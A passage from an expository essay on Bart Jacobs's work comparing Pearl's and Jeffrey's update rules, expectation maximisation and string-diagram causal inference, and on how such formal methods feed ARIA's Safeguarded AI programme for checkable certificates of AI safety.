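Averaging both sides over y with the weights τ(y) turns the left side into the drop in divergence and the right side into D(σ′, σ), the divergence of the new belief from the old. The drop is therefore at least as large as D(σ′, σ), which is never negative. In the disease test, the drop is 0.76 and this lower bound is 0.20.

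Both rules can raise the validity and lower the divergence in the same example, as they do on the disease test. Jeffrey's rule raises the validity of q to 0.293 there, which is higher than Pearl's rule achieves. Jacobs needed a channel with three outputs to find an example where each rule improves only one of the two quantities. In that example, Pearl's rule raises the validity from 0.31074 to 0.31079, while Jeffrey's lowers it to 0.31019. Jeffrey's rule lowers the divergence from 0.238 to 0.221, while Pearl's raises it to 0.240. The result for Jeffrey's rule also depends on the choice of measure, because Jacobs found a case where both rules increase the total variation distance, another common way to compare distributions.

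### The order of the evidence

Suppose the patient takes the test twice, and the doctor is 80 per cent sure that one result is positive and 80 per cent sure that the other is negative. Pearl's rule gives a probability of illness of about 1.1 per cent whichever result the doctor reads first. Jeffrey's rule gives 15.5 per cent if the doctor reads the probably positive result first, and 29.7 per cent if the doctor reads it second.

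Pearl updates commute because updating with p and then with q is the same as updating once with their conjunction p & q, which multiplies the two predicates element by element:

(ω|p)|q = ω|(p & q) = (ω|q)|p

A Jeffrey update instead replaces the current prediction with the observed distribution, so later evidence partly overrides what came before.

This looks like a defect, since the patient's health doesn't depend on the order in which the doctor reads the forms. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) goes further and calls Jeffrey's method unsound, mainly because the method adopts the reported probability exactly, as if the report had unlimited weight. It proposes instead merging all reports and then updating once, which makes their order irrelevant.

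One reply is that reversing the order of the percentages changes the evidence they represent. Before any test, a final opinion of 80 per cent requires evidence of about 64 to one. After the negative-looking result, the predicted positive rate is 7.7 per cent, and evidence of 48 to one is enough. The doctor must therefore have had different glimpses in the two cases. If one keeps the ratios fixed, the updates commute, but this is Pearl's rule again. I find this a good defence of Jeffrey's rule as a way to adopt a considered opinion, though it means that one cannot treat raw sensor readings as such opinions.

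The order of updates matters only in some cases under Jeffrey's rule. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013), which applies the rule to rankings instead of exact probabilities, attributes this order dependence to propositions that depend on each other, such as the results of two tests on the same patient. When reports conflict, *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) suggests mixing the observed distributions and updating once with the mixture.

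Jacobs sees the order dependence of Jeffrey's rule as a possible strength. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (Jacobs, 2025) compares "Alice is sick" followed by "Bob visits Alice" with the same sentences in reverse. In the first order Bob seems kind, and in the second he may seem to have made Alice ill. Bayesian updating cannot reproduce this effect if the two sentences are the only evidence, and in his talk Jacobs bet that the human mind uses Jeffrey's rule. The example supports that bet only weakly, because speakers usually tell events in the order they happened, so the order is itself evidence that a Bayesian listener could include.

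The equation for commuting updates was already in Jacobs's 2018 paper. The 2025 paper adds a derivation of the update formula from a duality between distributions and predicates, and argues that the usual notation P(E | D) cannot express commutativity because it hides the distribution. This is somewhat overstated, because textbooks write P(E | D, F), where the order of D and F makes no difference. But they lack a compact way to say that two successive updates give the same distribution in either order.

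Jacobs also concludes that evidence should be stored as a multiset, since a list records an order that Bayesian updating ignores. In one example, he updates a distribution of bird species with counts from two successive years, and swapping the years does not change the result. This makes sense only if the bird population stayed the same between the counts. If it changed, the model needs a channel from one year to the next.

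### Choosing a rule

Jacobs recommends Jeffrey's rule for correction, when a surprise forces someone to adjust to a new state of affairs, and Pearl's rule for improvement, when someone adds evidence to what they already believe. He illustrates the difference with an example from Franz Dietrich, Christian List and Richard Bradley. Ann thinks that Bob, a job applicant, is competent with probability 1/2, and relevant experience would raise this to 4/5. She opens his letter to learn about his experience, but first notices his poor English, which lowers the probability to 1/8. This is a Jeffrey update, because Ann did not expect to learn anything about his English and adopts a new opinion. She then reads that he has relevant experience, and an ordinary Bayesian update raises the probability to 4/11.

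Jacobs admitted in 2018 that this guidance "remains vague". In the 2025 talk he suggested instead that the tester sets the uncertainty in Pearl's rule and the evaluator sets it in Jeffrey's, but his slides still described the choice between the rules as unclear. The theorems cannot settle the choice either, because each rule does well by its own measure.

It seems more useful to ask where the number came from. If 80 per cent describes how reliably people read results in bad light, Pearl's rule is right, because the doctor has not yet allowed for the rarity of positives. If it is the opinion of a colleague who knows the patient population and has already allowed for that rarity, Jeffrey's rule is right, and Pearl's would count the prior twice. The figure alone doesn't show which case applies, so software that accepts such figures has to prompt the user for this information.

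### Several data items

The same choice arises when the evidence consists of several definite results. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) describes sending a puzzle to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics. A disease has a prevalence of 5 per cent, and a test for it is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 40 per cent of healthy people. Three tests give two positives and one negative. Jacobs asked for the probability of this outcome and the updated probability of illness. He deliberately did not say whether all three tests were on the same person.

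The evidence is a multiset of predicates, with "positive" twice and "negative" once. Pearl's rule updates with the conjunction of all three. Its value is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.081 for an ill person and 0.4 · 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.096 for a healthy one, so the probability of illness falls slightly, to 4.3 per cent. Jeffrey's rule updates separately with each result and averages the resulting probabilities. The probability of illness is 10.6 per cent after a positive result and 0.9 per cent after a negative one. The average, 2/3 · 10.6 + 1/3 · 0.9, is 7.3 per cent, so Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of illness, whereas Pearl's lowers it.

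Each rule has its own likelihood for the outcome. Pearl's is three times the validity of the conjunction, or 0.286, where the factor three counts the possible orders. Jeffrey's multiplies the validities of the single results, which gives 3 · 0.425² · 0.575, or 0.312. Each update raises its own rule's likelihood, but Pearl's update lowers Jeffrey's likelihood here, from 0.312 to 0.308. Of the 17 colleagues who replied, several used Pearl's update, some of them with Jeffrey's likelihood, and none used Jeffrey's update.

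Which answer is correct depends on who took the tests. If one person took all three, and the errors were independent, the conjunction is correct. If three random people took one test each, Jeffrey's likelihood is correct, and 7.3 per cent is the average probability of illness among the three. The survey is too small to tell us much about specialists in general, but it shows that a question can seem complete while leaving out the detail that determines the answer.

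### Expectation maximisation

In many learning problems, each data point has its own hidden cause, like the three people with one test each. Expectation maximisation is a standard algorithm for such problems. It starts with a guess at the distribution σ of hidden causes and the channel c from causes to data, and improves both repeatedly. The aim is to bring the prediction c ≫ σ close to the observed frequencies Flrn(ψ), where ψ is the multiset of data, by reducing the divergence between them. Jacobs describes one round in three steps:

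1. Invert the channel c, using the current σ, to get a channel d from data to hidden causes.
2. Replace σ with its Jeffrey update, σ′ = d ≫ Flrn(ψ).
3. Invert d, using Flrn(ψ), to get a new channel c′ from causes to data.

If c′ is unrestricted, the new prediction c′ ≫ σ′ equals Flrn(ψ) after one round. Jacobs calls this "ideal" expectation maximisation, but a perfect match only reproduces the data. Finding useful structure requires restricting the channel, for instance to coins with a fixed bias, and expectation maximisation then usually takes several rounds.

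A small example uses ten coins of two kinds, A and B, each tossed twice. Six coins show no heads, two show one head and two show two heads. Nobody knows which coin is which kind. The initial guess is that the kinds are equally common, and that A lands heads with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4.

Under this guess, a coin of kind A shows no heads with probability 9/16 and a coin of kind B with probability 1/16. By Bayes' rule, a coin with no heads is therefore of kind A with probability 9/10. For one head the probability is 1/2, and for two heads it is 1/10. Multiplying by the numbers of coins gives the expected numbers of each kind:

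| Heads | Coins | Expected kind A | Expected kind B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Total | 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Dividing the bottom row by ten gives the Jeffrey update, σ′ = 0.66|A⟩ + 0.34|B⟩. This update alone reduces the divergence from 0.176 to 0.099, consistent with the theorem that Jeffrey's rule never increases it.

The columns for A and B, divided by their totals, give the new channel c′. Taking the average share of heads in each column turns this channel back into a pair of coins. The 6.6 expected coins of kind A account for 13.2 tosses and 1 · 1.0 + 2 · 0.2 = 1.4 heads, so the new bias of A is 1.4 / 13.2, or about 0.11. For B it is 4.6 / 6.8, or about 0.68. The divergence is now 0.016, and the next round starts from these values.

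Jacobs tried the method on 1,000 numbers between 0 and 50, sampled from a mixture of three binomial distributions (the distributions of the number of heads in 50 tosses). After ten rounds the divergence settled at 0.026, with these results:

| Original weight | Recovered weight | Original bias | Recovered bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.250 | 0.254 |
| 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
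| 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.833 | 0.831 |

This was an easy test because the program was given the number of components, three, and the fact that all were binomial. The algorithm is also decades old, so Jacobs's contribution is to explain that re-estimating the hidden causes is a Jeffrey update and that the channel comes from inverting twice. In a 2023 paper, he applies the same approach to latent Dirichlet allocation, a model used to find topics in collections of text.

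## Use in AI systems whose reasoning can be checked

Jacobs's rules are explicit enough that a computer could check a derivation without trusting whoever produced it. That would help with AI systems that act in hospitals or power grids, where people want a guarantee as well as a good test record. Such a guarantee has three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, including how they respond to its actions. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A certificate is evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that a small, trusted program can check.

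For example, suppose an AI system uses the disease test and sends home everyone who tests negative. The world model is the prior ω together with the test t, and the specification allows at most 2 people in 1,000 to be both ill and sent home. One person in a hundred is ill and the test misses one ill person in ten, so the probability that someone is both ill and sent home is 1/100 · 1/10 = 1/1000, which is within the limit. This calculation is the certificate, and anyone can check it without knowing how the system found it.

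### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK funding body, wants to do this for much larger systems. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began with theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, asked for formal languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. The languages should cover Bayesian networks, causal models and differential equations, and let users combine models of different kinds. They should also support version control, so that a small change to a model requires only a small change to its certificate. The themes ARIA welcomed included string diagrams and sets of distributions. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and wanted the teams to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages.

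The call's standard of correctness requires the probability of harm to stay below an agreed limit in every model in a class, because nobody can be sure that any one model is right.

ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It had planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop AI systems that could use the new languages. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, said the reason was that general AI systems were improving so quickly that ARIA expected to achieve more by extending the tools than by training specialised systems to use them.

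In May 2026 Nora Ammann, a later director, wrote a second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million to tooling and makes cybersecurity the first application. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and puts more weight on making society resilient. The new thesis keeps the theory strand and its bet on category theory. Ammann argues that circuits, Petri nets (diagrams of concurrent processes) and string diagrams are all diagrams in the same mathematical sense, so one language could express them all. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

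### The categorical projects and Jacobs's link to them

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* creators page lists 22 projects by theory teams, and three are especially close to Jacobs's work. Fabio Zanasi's project aims to find complete axioms for string diagrams of probabilistic processes. With complete axioms, every true equation between two processes has a derivation, which a machine could check. Sam Staton's project at Oxford applies categorical probability to world models, including models with imprecise probabilities. Pawel Sobocinski's project in Tallinn combines Markov categories with diagrams for first-order logic to get a graphical language for specifications. An undated status list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project page marks Zanasi's project as closed and the other two as active. The first round of funding ran only until September 2025, so Zanasi's project may have ended on schedule.

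Jacobs is not on the list of teams, but he is connected to the programme through co-authors. His publication page lists several papers with Zanasi, one with Staton on a theorem of de Finetti, and one with Elena Di Lavore and Mario Román, who both belong to Staton's team. It also lists work with Alexandra Silva, who led another of the theory projects.

Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, acknowledge support from the Safeguarded AI programme, cite Jacobs's work on Bayesian networks and on causality, and extend one of his theorems. This is good evidence that the programme draws on his research, but not that it uses the book draft.

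### A causal intervention, rule by rule

The theorem comes from Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, who treat an intervention as an operation on diagrams. Their example, with invented numbers, is about smoking and cancer. It also records whether people have tar in their lungs. Out of 100 people:

| | People | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 22 | 20 |
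| Smokers without tar | 15 | 5 |
| Non-smokers with tar | 3 | 2 |
| Non-smokers without tar | 60 | 10 |

Cancer affects 25 of the 37 smokers, or 68 per cent, and 12 of the 63 non-smokers, or 19 per cent. But a tobacco company might object that certain genes make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. A trial that assigned people to smoke at random would settle the matter, but it would be unethical. The task is to predict its result from the table and this diagram:

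```
 Smoking    Tar    Cancer
    |        |       |
    |        |     [ h ]
    |        |     |   |
    |        +--o--+   |
    |           |      |
    |          [g]     |
    |           |      |
    +-----o-----+      |
          |            |
         [f]           |
          |            |
          +------o-----+
                 |
                [γ]
```

The distribution γ describes people's unobserved genes. The channel f gives the effect of genes on smoking, g the effect of smoking on tar, and h the joint effect of tar and genes on cancer. The table gives only the joint distribution of smoking, tar and cancer. The derivation below follows the 2025 paper by Jacobs and colleagues, which uses the shaded normalisation boxes and the removal rule.

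1. Cut the diagram by replacing f with a discarder and a uniform distribution on smoking. The definition of an intervention allows this change and leaves every other box alone.
2. Discard the tar output. Two copiers now have a discarded branch, and the copy and discard equations turn each of them into a plain wire.
3. Condition on smoking by bending its wire into an input and shading the diagram. The boxes g, h and γ can move out because their probabilities add up to one. The uniform distribution stays inside, and the removal rule deletes the shaded box because both values of smoking have positive probability. The result is the effect of smoking on cancer, do = h ∘ (g ⊗ γ).
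4. Find g from the table. Discard cancer in the original diagram and condition on smoking. The same rules leave only g, provided that the data include both smokers and non-smokers.
5. Condition cancer on tar and smoking in the original diagram. A rule for nested boxes splits the shaded box in two, and the definition of inversion replaces one part with f†, a channel from smoking back to genes. The removal rule deletes the rest if every probability in g is positive. The result is a channel k = h ∘ (id ⊗ f†), which the table also supplies.
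6. Replace γ in step 3 with f† ∘ f ∘ γ, which is equal to it by the inversion equation. Here f ∘ γ is just the observed distribution of smoking, σ_S.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 together give do = k ∘ (g ⊗ σ_S), in which the unknown boxes γ, f and h no longer appear. As a formula, this is

do(s)(c) = Σ_t g(s)(t) · Σ_s′ σ_S(s′) · k(t, s′)(c)

Statisticians call it the front-door formula. The inner sum is 0.37 · 20/22 + 0.63 · 2/3 ≈ 0.756 for people with tar and 0.37 · 5/15 + 0.63 · 10/60 ≈ 0.228 for people without. Since 22 of the 37 smokers have tar, the predicted cancer rate if everyone is made to smoke is 22/37 · 0.756 + 15/37 · 0.228, or 54 per cent. If nobody smokes, it is 25 per cent. Genes therefore explain part of the observed gap, but most of it remains. With other numbers, the effect could vanish or even reverse while the correlation in the data stayed just as strong.

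A program could check every step by matching part of the diagram against the left side of a rule, replacing it with the right side, and testing a simple condition on the numbers. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, g would contain zeros and the checker would have to reject step 5. The data would then include no smokers without tar, so they could not show how likely such people are to get cancer.

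The 2018 paper gets the same percentages differently, by removing g from the diagram. This leaves a channel with a hole in it, which requires working in a larger category. The paper also proves the method works for any single variable, as long as no chain of hidden common causes links that variable to something it directly affects.

### Software and proof assistants

Jacobs and Kenta Cho presented EfProb, a library for probabilistic calculations, in 2017. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) introduces a language for stating decision problems. It cites work on functional decision theory, which evaluates the procedure behind a choice, and on agents who forget their earlier choices. The language therefore seems to be meant for puzzles in which people disagree about how to interpret the problem.

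A command to observe data in a probabilistic program corresponds to a bent wire in a diagram, and a command to normalise corresponds to a shaded box. A compiler could therefore apply the removal rule to make a program faster without changing its meaning, but Jacobs and colleagues leave automating their diagram rewriting to future work.

Researchers have already formalised much of the underlying theory in proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. In *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness*, Sargsyan (2026) used the proof assistant Cubical Agda to verify that finite distributions form a Markov category. Sargsyan also verified Bayesian conditioning and, for small causal models, the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, the standard rules for reasoning about interventions.

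Sargsyan also found that a standard axiom is too weak for conditioning. The axiom lets one swap two random choices when the second has the same odds whatever the outcome of the first. Evidence can change these odds by different amounts depending on that outcome, so the swap needs a more general axiom. Someone writing an informal proof could easily miss this.

*Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) uses another proof assistant, Lean, to compare two descriptions of an intervention. One deletes the arrows into a variable, and the other replaces the variable's mechanism with a constant. Makhija proves that both leave the same dependencies, but the two can differ if a graph supplied with the model contains unused arrows. The result covers only deterministic models, so it checks the cut in step 1 but none of the conditioning.

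### When the model is wrong

A derivation can be correct even if the diagram it starts from is false. Suppose someone leaves out the genes and lets smoking affect cancer both directly and through tar. This diagram fits the table perfectly, but a correct derivation from it predicts a cancer rate of 68 per cent if everyone smokes, compared with 54 per cent in the first derivation, and a checker would accept both.

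Ammann accepts that as proofs become easy to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people inspect them. String diagrams help because they show the assumptions as missing wires. Ammann also proposes monitoring a system while it runs to check whether new observations still fit the model. This would detect a change in the rate of a disease, but it could not show which of the two smoking diagrams is correct, because both predict the same observations until someone intervenes.

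### Sets of distributions

Even when the structure is right, the numbers may be uncertain. In the clinic example, suppose we know only that between 1 and 3 per cent of patients are ill. The probability of sending an ill person home is then between 1 and 3 in 1,000, so nobody can guarantee that it stays within the limit of 2. Treating every rate in the range as equally likely would hide the problem, because the average is exactly 2 in 1,000 and the system would pass. Imprecise probability avoids this by keeping the whole set of possible distributions, so a certificate has to hold for all of them.

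Sets of distributions are hard to compose. Jacobs's approach uses multisets partly because no distributive law exists between ordinary sets and distributions. Convex sets of distributions, which contain every mixture of their members, do form a monad, but the order of independent steps can affect the result. Sets can also lose information. If two clinics have the same unknown rate of illness, the difference between their rates is zero, but a program that stores only a range of 1 to 3 per cent for each clinic allows a difference of up to two percentage points.

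Jack Liell-Cock, a member of Staton's team, and Staton solve this by naming each source of uncertainty. Parts of a model that use the same name share the same unknown value. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents IMP, a programming language based on this idea. IMP compiles a program into a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no choices, without fixing the unknown probabilities. The same diagram can then give exact answers or upper and lower bounds.

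Sarkis and Zanasi adapt this approach to string diagrams. They draw each unknown yes-or-no choice as an extra wire, separate from the inputs and outputs. A diagram with n such wires stands for 2^n channels, one for each combination of choices. Extra wires also represent interventions, so the observed model and the model after an intervention are two settings of one diagram. The 2018 theorem about single interventions still holds, with one more step in the proof. These graded diagrams are the most direct answer so far to the objection that Jacobs's framework can't express this kind of uncertainty, but the number of channels doubles with each unknown choice.

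### Continuous quantities and the cost of inference

Jacobs's draft is mainly about discrete probability, whereas power grids and medical devices involve continuous quantities such as voltage and dosage. The basic notions carry over to the continuous case. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes the continuous counterpart of channels in Lean's main mathematics library, and Sarkis and Zanasi derive axioms for diagrams of Gaussian (bell-curve) processes. The smoking derivation is harder to extend because two independent continuous measurements are exactly equal with probability zero, so bending a wire would leave nothing to normalise. Jacobs and colleagues say that continuous models need a different approach and suggest a theory of partial processes as a possible basis.

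Exact inference can also be slow, since computing time may grow exponentially with the number of variables. ARIA's 2024 call prioritized short descriptions over computing time, but a controller that has to react within a second can't wait for a long calculation. However, a certificate often needs only an upper bound on the probability of harm, and checking a bound can be much easier than finding one. Ammann's plan relies on this difference. AI systems would do the computationally intensive search, for instance by training a neural network to act as the certificate, while the checker would stay small enough for people to trust.
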